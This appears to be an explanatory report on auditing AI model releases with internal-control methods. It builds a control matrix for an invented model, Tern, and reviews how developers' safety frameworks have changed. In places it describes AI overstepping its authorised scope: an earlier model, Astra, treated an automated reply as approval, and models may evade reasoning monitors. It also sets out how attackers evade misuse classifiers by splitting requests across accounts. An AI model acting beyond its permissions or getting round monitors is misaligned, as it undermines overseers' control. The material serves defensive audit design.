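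COSO suggests that organisations may therefore have to redefine "control failure", setting tolerances on several measures instead of a simple pass or fail. For a misuse classifier, the owner might set one limit on the share of attack requests it misses and another on the share of legitimate requests it blocks. This seems sensible as long as people set the limits before they see the results, because otherwise they can set the tolerance at whatever the classifier achieves.

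Some controls that appear manual rely on AI. COSO distinguishes between a manager who approves accounting entries using only an AI system's output and one who first redoes some or all of the matching. In the first case, the company is relying on the AI, and COSO expects the company to keep stronger evidence, including the prompt, the configuration and the model version. Similarly, an analyst deciding whether to suspend an account may have read the user's conversation or only a model's summary of it, and a matrix could describe both as "human review".

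Anyone who can change a control's settings should not also approve its results. Auditors call this segregation of duties. COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which staff gradually loosen the settings of an automated process until it handles too much without review. An engineer who gets daily complaints about blocked requests has a motive to loosen a classifier. In COSO's example of software that posts accounting entries, several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of the results. COSO also recommends expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts, which would suit the exemptions that developers give to trusted customers.

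### Following the path to harm

Auditors can work out which controls a risk needs by tracing how the harm would happen. Gomez and colleagues do this for the risk that outsiders misuse a model's hacking ability to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. They map the pathways to such an attack, break a pathway into steps, and mark the control points where the company could interrupt it. Each control point is then a candidate for an audit.

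| Control point | Level | What an auditor would want to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability evaluation | Model | It identifies hacking ability accurately before release |
| Safety classifier | Model | It reliably blocks dangerous output, even when users try to get around it |
| Monitoring after release | System | It detects patterns of misuse in live traffic |
| Incident response | System | Staff can contain confirmed misuse and repair the damage |
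| Deployment decision | Governance | The people deciding give cyber risk its proper weight |

A user might open an account, ask for help breaking into a hospital's network and get no help. The user then splits the job into pieces that each look harmless, collects the answers, assembles a program and runs it. The developer evaluates the model and decides whether to deploy it before the user opens the account. The classifier acts on each request and answer, monitoring can detect the activity over the days or weeks the user is working, and incident response starts once someone has noticed.

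Tracing the path also shows where controls are missing. If the user spreads the pieces over five accounts, a classifier that reads one message at a time and an analyst who reviews one account at a time may both miss the problem. The company would need a way to link accounts. Theft of the weights bypasses all these controls, so it needs a separate path.

A governance audit alone cannot show whether test results are sound. According to Gomez and colleagues, a system-level audit can show whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the company should have released the model. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they don't show whether staff respond to alerts. A serious risk therefore needs controls and tests at more than one level.

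The sample audit plan in the same paper allows 100 days for the cyber evaluation, 100 for the classifier and 80 for incident response. The total for these three control points is 280 days, more than one auditor works in a year.

### A worked matrix

In this invented example, a company is about to offer a new model, Tern, to paying customers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. Tern can use tools to run code, browse the web and operate other programs that customers connect to it. The company keeps the model's weights on its own computers. Its safety framework requires safeguards for a model with Tern's hacking ability. The company's auditors have drawn up this matrix.

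| Risk | Control | Owner | Type | Frequency | Evidence | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. A user gets serious help with a cyberattack | C1. A misuse classifier blocks dangerous requests and answers | Head of safeguards engineering | Preventive, automated | Every request and answer | Log of scores, blocks and changes to settings | Send known and new attack requests; compare live settings with approved ones |
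| R1 | C2. Staff monitor accounts and suspend abusers | Head of misuse investigations | Detective and corrective, partly automated | Alerts at all hours; review within a day | Alerts, case notes, times of suspension | Follow a sample of alerts through to a decision |
| R2. Evaluations miss a dangerous capability | C3. A reviewer from outside the evaluation team checks the evaluation report | Head of model risk | Detective, manual | Each release, before sign-off | Review notes, questions and replies, raw results | Repeat part of the review from the raw results |
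| R3. The version released is not the one evaluated | C4. The deployment system compares cryptographic fingerprints | Head of release engineering | Preventive, automated | Every deployment | Both fingerprints, the time and the result | Recompute both; try to deploy an altered copy in a test environment |
| R4. Executives approve the release with a safeguard requirement unmet | C5. A sign-off gate records dissent and sends exceptions to the board for approval | Chief risk officer | Preventive, manual | Each release, and each widening of access | Signed checklist, written objections, board minutes | Compare each requirement with the evidence available on the day of sign-off |
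| R5. The model acts outside its authorised scope | C6. Technical limits restrict what the model may reach and do | Head of agent engineering | Preventive, automated | Every use of a tool | Permission settings, log of refused actions | Attempt forbidden actions in a sealed copy of the system |
| R5 | C7. A monitor watches the model's actions and shuts down the session | Head of security operations | Detective and corrective, automated | Throughout every session | Alerts, shutdown times, incident notes | Stage a forbidden action and time the shutdown |

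R1 and R5 are harms to people outside the company. R2, R3 and R4 hurt nobody directly, but any of them could mean that the company released Tern while misunderstanding R1 or R5. The control column leaves out the evaluation, which supplies the results that the reviewer checks under C3 and that executives compare with the framework's requirements under C5.

The matrix also deliberately omits refusal training. Staff rated the inherent risk for R1 on the compliant version of Tern, and the company does not count refusals as reducing that risk afterwards. This may make the rating too high, but it does not count anything twice. For R5, staff rated the finished model.

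C4 uses a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different fingerprint. The evaluation team records the fingerprint of the weights it tested, and the deployment system fingerprints the weights it is about to launch and stops if the two differ. Tern could still behave differently with the same weights, because its behaviour also depends on its standing instructions and connected tools. COSO treats prompts, thresholds and data connections as settings that need a version history and approval for each change. The company would have to do the same, and also fingerprint the files that hold these settings.

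To sign off under C5, executives work through the framework's requirements one at a time, and anyone on the release team can object in writing. If a requirement remains unmet, only the board can grant an exception. One test that Gomez and colleagues propose is whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved concerns. Without the written record, an auditor would have to ask people months later whether they had objected, and some would have left.

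C6 has to be a limit that no message to Tern can remove, because Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. C7 monitors Tern's actions because a model may evade monitoring of its written reasoning.

### Owners and evidence

An owner is the person responsible for a control. COSO says owners should have both the authority to make changes and accountability for the outcome, so a mid-level engineer who cannot stop a launch would be a poor owner for C5, however diligent. No internal auditor is listed as an owner, for the same reason that auditors do not sign the release.

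The evidence column often needs attention before launch. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident, and had logged too little of the conversation. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. For C2, this means deciding now how long to keep the conversations behind each alert. If staff delete them after 30 days and the auditors arrive after 60, the auditors can count the suspensions but cannot judge whether they were right.

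COSO calls for enough documentation to show what staff evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but warns against burdens that undermine efficiency. Where software already produces the record, as with C4, good evidence takes almost no effort to collect. Good evidence for C3 is harder to get because a reviewer's signature proves only that someone signed. The matrix therefore also requires the reviewer's questions and the replies.

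### Which controls are key

A key control is one whose failure would leave a risk above the accepted level even if the other controls worked. Auditors test key controls first. C3, C4 and C5 are each the only control for their risk, so each is key unless its risk would be within the accepted level with no control.

C1 is key because an attacker who gets past the classifier may have what they need within minutes. C2 can also be key, even though it acts only after the fact, because it limits how many attempts a user can make. To use invented figures, suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting past the classifier. A user whom staff suspend after 20 attempts then has about a 2% chance of succeeding, compared with about 86% for a user who can make 2,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so stopping them early matters even more. C2 would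 be weaker if users could easily open new accounts.

The status of C7 depends on what the customer lets Tern do. If Tern can only read and edit files in one folder, the limits under C6 may reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Tern can send email and change live servers, its permissions allow many harmful actions, and C7 may be the only control that stops them.

Nearly every control in this matrix is key because the matrix has only seven controls. A real matrix would probably also list measures that help only a little, such as staff training, warnings to customers and terms of use, and the "key" label would then be more useful for deciding where auditors spend their time.

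Two controls listed against the same risk do not always give two layers of protection. If the alerts that start an account review under C2 come from the C1 classifier, a request that gets past the classifier raises no alert. The matrix shows two controls, and auditors would have to trace where the alerts come from to discover that both controls fail together.

### Ready-made guidance

Auditors don't have to start from a blank table. COSO provides risks, suggested controls and sample metrics for eight uses of generative AI, such as extracting data, processing transactions and producing forecasts. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a general catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including 13 in a domain for the security of models. The closest matches for Tern's controls look like this:

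| Control | COSO | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Prompt filters and blocked topics | Filters on output, with regular attempts to defeat them |
| C2 | One system for alerts, with quality checks on closed cases | Evidence that staff reviewed anomalies and acted in time |
| C3 | Independent challenge reviews | Independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes |
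| C4 | Records of model versions and approved changes | Signed weights, which staff validate before deployment |
| C5 | A record of dissent when reviewers disagree | Documented approval by people in specified roles |
| C6 | Approval for changes to automated workflows | Isolated environments for tools and plugins |
| C7 | Reviews of overrides and escalations | Monitoring for unusual patterns of tool use |

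COSO wrote mainly for companies that use AI in their own work, so much of its advice is about finding out which AI tools staff have adopted without approval, deciding what data staff may enter, and checking outputs before relying on them. These companies also depend on vendors. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. The update is a customer's version of R3, in which a system no longer matches the one people tested. But customers normally cannot fingerprint a vendor's weights, so they have to keep testing the results.

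COSO's controls mostly guard against output that is wrong, biased or confidential, such as an invented fact in a report to shareholders. R1 concerns accurate output that can cause harm. For example, an accurate, well-explained program for hacking a hospital would score well on measures of accuracy and completeness. In COSO's example of an automated workflow failing, an AI system sent an audit file to a junior employee because of a wrong label. This is also mild compared with Astra's simulated supply chain attacks.

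COSO's advice about people is the part of its guidance that carries over to a release decision. Named owners, segregation of duties, approval by several people and a written record of dissent suit C5 as well as they suit financial accounts. Developers also use AI in their back offices (one of the guidance's five authors works in finance at Meta), so the auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI who work on financial controls could apply most of the guidance directly.

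The AI Controls Matrix is closer to what a developer needs because it divides responsibilities by role. Bregkou lists five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* covers due diligence on the companies that supply the AI, which a developer checking its own model can mostly skip. But the company behind Tern has more than one role. For agents, the audit steps for model providers concentrate on the model's built-in guardrails and the limits the provider has documented. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that the company has formally defined each agent's role, authorised actions and access to other software. This check fits C6 better, and an auditor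 who read only the model provider guidelines would miss it.

The catalogue is strongest on security and less specific about whether a company should release a model at all. Its steps for secure deployment call for documented approvals but do not mention a capability threshold, an unmet safeguard or an exception that goes to the board. A developer could satisfy them and still leave R4 unaddressed. The auditor has to add those criteria from the company's own safety framework.

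Bregkou also compares the catalogue with laws and other standards. By the Alliance's own ratings, 50 of the 247 objectives have a full match in the European Union's AI Act, 112 have a partial match and 85 have none. These figures show how far the catalogue goes beyond the Act, but a company worried about compliance would want to know how much of the Act the catalogue covers, which they do not show.

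Neither source provides the information for the company-specific columns, such as who owns the classifier, how soon someone reads an alert, and what test the auditors will run. Parts of a developer's matrix are already public. For example, Anthropic's four layers of safeguards could be listed in a control column. But a developer has good reason to keep the completed matrix private. Gomez and colleagues warn that details of how controls work can help an adversary get around them, and a matrix with test results would show an attacker which controls had failed.

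## Testing whether a control is well designed

A control's design is effective if following it exactly as written would reduce the risk as intended. Auditors test the design before they check whether staff follow it, because staff can follow a procedure perfectly without reducing the risk. For example, if two executives sign a form before every launch regardless of the test results, an auditor could find every signature in place without learning whether the models were safe to release.

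The test has five steps:

1. State the risk, including who could do what wrong.
2. Choose the criteria, which are the standards, policies or laws against which to judge the control.
3. Walk one case through the control from start to finish, sitting with each person involved and looking at the documents they use. Auditors call this a walkthrough.
4. At each point in the walkthrough, ask what could go wrong and what in the design would stop it.
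5. Conclude whether the control, as written, would reduce the risk as far as the company claims.

A walkthrough often reveals what the written procedure leaves out. For example, the procedure might call for executives to review the evaluation report, but they receive only a one-slide summary. Because a walkthrough follows a single case, it can expose a gap in the design but can't establish that staff follow the design every time.

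### A sign-off gate that fails

C5, Tern's sign-off gate, is meant to stop executives from approving a release while a safeguard requirement is unmet. The criteria come from the company's safety framework, which contains those requirements. An auditor would check whether the procedure names a threshold, an approver with no stake in the launch date, the evidence the approver needs, a way to escalate objections, and a rule for exceptions.

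Suppose the first draft of C5 read: "Before launch, the head of product and the chief executive confirm that safety testing is satisfactory. Staff raise significant concerns with their managers."

The auditor walks Tern through this draft. The framework requires the misuse classifier to block at least 99% of a fixed set of attack requests, but in the latest test it blocked 96%, so four times as many got through as the framework allows. An engineer tells her manager she thinks the launch should wait. The manager reports to the head of product, who has promised customers a date, and decides the fix can come later. The two executives see a slide headed "Safety testing complete", agree that this sounds satisfactory, and sign.

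Nobody has broken the procedure, yet the company has released Tern with a requirement unmet. The auditor would conclude that the design is ineffective and recommend changes like these:

| Question | First draft | Repaired C5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold? | "Satisfactory" | Each requirement in the framework, with its figure. A missing or unclear result counts as unmet |
| Who approves? | The head of product and the chief executive | The chief risk officer, whose pay does not depend on the launch, marks each requirement as met or unmet. Executives can sign only if all are met |
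| On what evidence? | A slide | The full test report, the raw results and the fingerprint of the version tested |
| How can staff escalate? | Through their own manager | In writing to a named director, at least five working days before launch |
| What about exceptions? | No rule | Only the board can grant one, in writing, with a temporary safeguard and an expiry date |

When the auditor traces Tern through the repaired gate, the chief risk officer marks the classifier requirement as unmet. The executives can wait for a better classifier or ask the board for an exception, perhaps to sell Tern only to vetted customers for 30 days. The board might still decide poorly, but it would know about the 96% figure.

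The rule that an unclear result counts as unmet matters because evaluations are often inconclusive, and without the rule a weak test would make it easier to launch a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a similar rule. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic handled exceptions differently from the repaired C5. If the company could not put a required safeguard in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure that gave the same level of assurance. They had to share their plan with the board but did not need its approval. If no interim measure was adequate, the company would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. This process is faster than waiting for a board meeting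 and has a clear fallback. But the two people who approved releases also judged whether the interim measure was as good as the required safeguard, so an auditor would probably recommend an independent check.

The repaired gate still gives staff a reason to find that a requirement is met when failing it would delay the release. If the 96% score would delay Tern by six weeks, someone may suggest that some of the test requests were unrealistic. The set has 1,000 requests, and removing 31 of the 40 that got through would raise the score to just over 99%. C5 therefore also needs a rule that bars anyone on the release team from changing the test set after seeing the results.

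### When the developer can rewrite the criteria

Tern's company also wrote the framework that contains the 99% requirement, and it can change the framework too. Anthropic has the best public record of a developer changing its own framework, covering nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. It committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. Anthropic wrote that the catastrophic risk from other language models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. It envisaged loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state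 developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

GovAI points out that version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger itself. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 2.2 this clause is in a footnote to a paragraph about how the company changes its policy, so an auditor who read only the main text would have thought the requirements were firmer than they were.

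Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned more demanding ones, such as securing model weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), what the company must do depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
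|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
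| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means the model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, none of these commitments requires a delay. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an auditor cannot test that, because a company that considered a pause and decided against it would have complied.

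A walkthrough would also expose a gap in the table. Someone has to decide whether the evidence about competitors is "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The decision would presumably fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases.

### Why Anthropic changed the commitment

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would be ready to help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone, but this has not happened. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state attackers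 as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

Anthropic also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. According to GovAI, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The repaired C5 has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

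On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic may have retired a criterion that nobody could apply, or it may have raised the threshold as its models reached it. An auditor would want to see the dated drafts and board papers before deciding which.

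GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite. It worried most that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, which will not react the same way to a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies a release. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may copy the weaker commitment without the extra transparency. GovAI also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice whatever its competitors did, such as requiring board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level.

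Other critics say Anthropic let people believe the old commitment was binding even though the company could change it at any time. Some had relied on that belief and now trust the new commitments less.

GovAI nevertheless came to a more positive view. It had always thought a pause unlikely, and it prefers a company that admits its constraints to one that makes promises it won't follow in practice. It also values the Risk Reports and the new public list of safety goals, though it notes that Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework".

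Honesty is a good reason to trust the document more, but it doesn't make the release gate stronger. Much of what was a preventive control in version 1.0 is closer to a detective one in version 3.4. Version 1.0 required staff to delay a model whose safeguards fell short. Under version 3.4, they could release a model that they consider a high risk in absolute terms, as long as none of the delay commitments applies. They would have to explain the decision publicly and, if it relied heavily on marginal risk, get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

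### Smaller changes to thresholds

The rewrite drew public criticism, but smaller edits to a framework can also change whether a model passes. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, the model has to replace expertise held by only a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach, while the second makes it easier. To find out which matters more, an auditor would have to apply both versions to the same model.

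The threshold for automating AI research has mostly become harder to reach. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year before AI contributed much to it, and still does, but would now have slowed to 5 without AI's help. Version 3.1 would count this as a doubling, because 10 is twice 5, but version 3.4 would not, because it also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic explains that a steady pace may be a sign that progress will continue as before, whereas the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable argument, but the change also means that the firmest commitments to delay apply to fewer models.

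The timing of a change to a control can give an auditor reason to look more closely. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it removed from the ASL-3 security standard any requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak available to many users was the more likely danger. That may be correct, but an auditor would still ask whether the company could have met the earlier requirement.

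The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people who approve releases can therefore start a rule change but can't complete one alone. This is a safeguard if the directors know which upcoming release a change would affect, so an auditor could recommend that every proposal include that information.

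### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to reduce its own requirements for a dangerous capability if it could confirm that another developer had released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce any reduction, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

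Google DeepMind kept more discretion over its safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described them as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to audit, because an auditor could look for the announcement, the evidence about the competitor and the comparison of safeguards. Anthropic's old footnote required a public acknowledgement but set no minimum level of protection, and Google DeepMind's wording gives an auditor almost nothing to check. Even OpenAI's conditions depend on its knowledge of a competitor's safeguards, which the competitor has good reason to keep secret.

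### Whether auditors may judge the criteria

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, require auditors to assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. Auditors use those criteria if they are adequate. Otherwise, they have to identify appropriate ones through discussion with the board, senior management or both. Checking only compliance would not meet this requirement, because the auditor would have to accept whatever the framework required on the day of the release.

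This allows an auditor to report that "satisfactory" is too vague to test, or that staff changed a threshold after seeing a result. The auditor can also ask whether a requirement would achieve its purpose. Suppose Tern's classifier meets its 99% target, and each attack request independently has a 1% chance of getting through. A user who tries 100 times then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the framework's stated aim is to make serious help with a cyberattack unlikely, the 99% target is inadequate unless account monitoring stops such users early.

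The board decides how much cyber risk is acceptable, and the auditor has left that decision to the board. An auditor who wanted 99.9% only because they think the world deserves better protection would be making the decision for the board.

Giving auditors this role raises reasonable objections. They may know less about classifiers than the engineers do, and if they settle the criteria with management, the people under audit help choose the standard. Outside specialists can add expertise. If management resists, the chief audit executive can take the disagreement to the board and report that compliance with the framework provides little assurance about the risk itself. Laws can also supply criteria that the company cannot rewrite.

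### Approvals that outlive their basis

Suppose the company approves Tern in March to run code and edit files in one folder. In May, a product manager connects it to customers' email. In July, engineers update the weights, and by September a hospital is using Tern to decide which patients to call first. The March approval is still on file and correctly signed, but it doesn't cover the email access, the new weights or the hospital's use.

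In a 2026 post for the Oxford Business Blog, Eva M. Erpenbach describes this problem in companies that use AI. A tool adopted to support decisions may in effect make them once employees routinely defer to it, and a tool for summarising documents may end up ranking them. She recommends that boards hold "functional continuity reviews", in which directors periodically check whether a system still does the same job, carries the same level of risk and influences the same decisions as when they approved it. These reviews would be a useful addition to C5, but an annual review could come months after someone gave Tern access to email.

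A better design would combine regular reviews with events that trigger a new one. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reconsidered its approval of the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. It also repeated comprehensive testing of a model after six months of accumulated improvements in areas such as fine-tuning and prompting, or when the model's performance on relevant tests had risen as much as training with four times the computing power would have raised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a test sooner. These triggers mainly track a model's capabilities. If an old model gains access to email, it can do much more damage, but its test scores may not change.

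Tern's matrix requires sign-off for each release and each widening of access. An auditor would point out that "widening of access" could mean more customers, more tools or both. The company could fix this by listing the changes that cancel an approval: new weights, new tools or permissions, a new group of customers, or a new use where mistakes could seriously hurt people. The fingerprints under C4 would automatically reveal changes to the weights and settings, but not the hospital's new use, which staff would have to look for in customer reports and usage data.

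If every small edit to Tern's instructions went back to the executives, they would soon start signing without reading. Minor changes could go to the chief risk officer's staff instead, with a short written reason for treating them as minor. The product manager who wants the email connection should not decide whether it is a minor change.

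## Testing whether a control worked in practice

Once satisfied with a control's design, an auditor checks whether people and software carried it out as written every time they should have. Auditors call this operating effectiveness. Tern's repaired sign-off gate, C5, requires the chief risk officer to mark each safeguard requirement as met or unmet after reading the full test report. If she was on holiday and a deputy marked the requirements after reading only a summary, the gate did not operate for that release.

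Financial auditors have the most detailed rules for testing whether a control worked. Many are in *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. The standard is for external auditors looking for errors in accounts, so it does not bind auditors of model releases, but they can use most of its procedures. It requires auditors to ask whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well, and the deputy might lack either.

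### Four kinds of test

The PCAOB lists four procedures in order of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. For C3, in which a reviewer from outside the evaluation team checks Tern's evaluation report, they would look like this:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the reviewer how she checked the report | She describes what she usually does, or what she believes happened |
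| Observation | Sits beside her during a review | She takes more care because someone is watching |
| Inspection | Reads her notes, her questions and the replies, and checks the dates | She wrote the notes afterwards, or asked easy questions |
| Reperformance | Takes the raw results and repeats part of the review | The auditor lacks the skill to notice what she missed |

Under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. It is still a sensible place to start, because staff often know where a procedure fails and will say so if asked.

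Gomez and colleagues give example tests for each phase of a model's life, and most are inspections. An auditor might check the history of the training code for changes that nobody authorised or documented. For red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, the auditor reads the raw logs and checks whether engineers repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts that had worked. The auditor can easily turn this inspection into a reperformance by having someone reword a successful attack and try it again.

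Another of their tests is whether evaluators used rigorous methods to draw out the model's abilities. The report will probably name the methods, but the auditor would have to rerun a few tasks and compare the scores to learn whether the evaluators applied the methods properly.

Reperformance often requires access to material that the company guards closely. Gomez and colleagues suggest that generalist auditors get ordinary access to policies and minutes, and that technical specialists examine weights and attack logs in a "clean room", a secure environment with no outside network connection and no way to export data. The company would log everything the specialists do there.

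An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, as the PCAOB notes. Getting one altered copy of Tern past C4 is enough to show that C4 has a problem, but even after the system blocks ten altered copies, an eleventh might still get through.

### The fingerprint test

C4 is meant to ensure that the company releases the version of Tern that it evaluated. Gomez and colleagues' example tests include comparing the released version with the evaluated one, which gives about as definite an answer as an audit of a model release can.

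The auditor first needs a list of every deployment of Tern. It should come from the logs of the servers that customers use, because a list from the release engineers could omit a deployment that bypassed their system. The auditor then compares fingerprints for each deployment. The fingerprints below are invented and shorter than real ones.

| Source of the fingerprint | March launch | July update |
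|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team's record, made on the day of the tests | 7c1e 90ab | 7c1e 90ab |
| Archived copy of the tested weights, recomputed by the auditor | 7c1e 90ab | 7c1e 90ab |
| Weights on the customer servers, recomputed by the auditor | 7c1e 90ab | e04d 3f72 |

In March the evaluation team's record matches the weights on the servers. In July the weights have changed but the record has not, so customers are using a version for which the auditor can find no evaluation. Perhaps the deployment system failed to stop the launch, or an engineer overrode it. The team may also have tested the new version and filed the results somewhere else. The auditor should be able to find out which happened from the deployment log and a few conversations.

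If the recorded fingerprint does not match the archived copy, someone either recorded the wrong fingerprint or altered the archive. Until the auditor knows which, nobody can be sure what the team tested.

The auditor repeats the comparison for the files that hold Tern's standing instructions and tool settings. Nobody needs to read or copy the weights, because the auditor runs the fingerprint program inside the clean room and takes out only the short strings.

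Matching fingerprints show that the right version was deployed, but not that C4 would block the wrong one, since nobody may ever have tried to deploy it. To test this, the auditor changes a single number in a copy of the weights and tries to deploy the copy in a test environment that runs the same deployment software. The auditor should also try any emergency route, because engineers in a hurry will use it.

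Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a different fingerprint from the tested model it came from, so C4 would block every legitimate launch of a compressed model, and engineers would get used to overriding it. The simplest remedy is to evaluate the compressed version, since that is the one customers will use.

### What a clean sample can show

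An auditor can recompute a handful of fingerprints, but can't follow up every alert that Tern's monitoring produces in a year. When a control operates often, auditors test a random sample of the cases.

Suppose a control fails in a share *p* of all cases. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the sample is clean, the auditor wants to know how high the failure rate could be before such a lucky result became implausible, and the usual cut-off is a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

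*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | About 1% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer. If the auditor finds one failure in 25 cases, the limit rises from 11.3% to about 17.6%.

The top row shows the problem with auditing releases. A company that made four releases last year and followed the sign-off procedure each time has a clean record, but a control that failed half the time would produce the same record in about one year out of 16. With only four releases, the auditor examines all of them instead of sampling. This removes the uncertainty about those four but provides little evidence about the fifth. Counting each safeguard requirement as a separate case helps less than it seems to. Twenty requirements over four releases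 make 80 decisions, but the same few people made all 20 decisions for a release on the same day, with the same launch date in mind, so those decisions aren't independent.

Tern's misuse classifier has the opposite problem. It makes so many decisions that an auditor could easily draw 300 at random, find them all correct and report a failure rate below about 1%. But if one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at a cyberattack, the sample has only about a 0.3% chance of including one, so the auditor would probably have tested the classifier only on ordinary requests, such as help with homework or spreadsheets.

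Sampling only from known attacks is better, but it misses attacks that nobody has recognised yet. Attackers also keep trying until something works, then reuse it and tell other people. A gap that covers a tiny share of possible requests can therefore account for nearly all the requests from someone who has found it. For this reason, the planned test for C1 includes new attacks as well as known ones. The result should state who tried to get through, how long they had and what access they were given, because a failure rate would mean very little without those details.

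The PCAOB advises auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. This seems especially important for a classifier, because engineers could train it on last year's test requests. It also gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period or are done close to the date of the conclusion. For Tern's alerts, 25 cases spread over the year, including some from weekends and some from the week after launch, would be much more informative than 25 from a quiet week in January.

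### Lapses in following a policy

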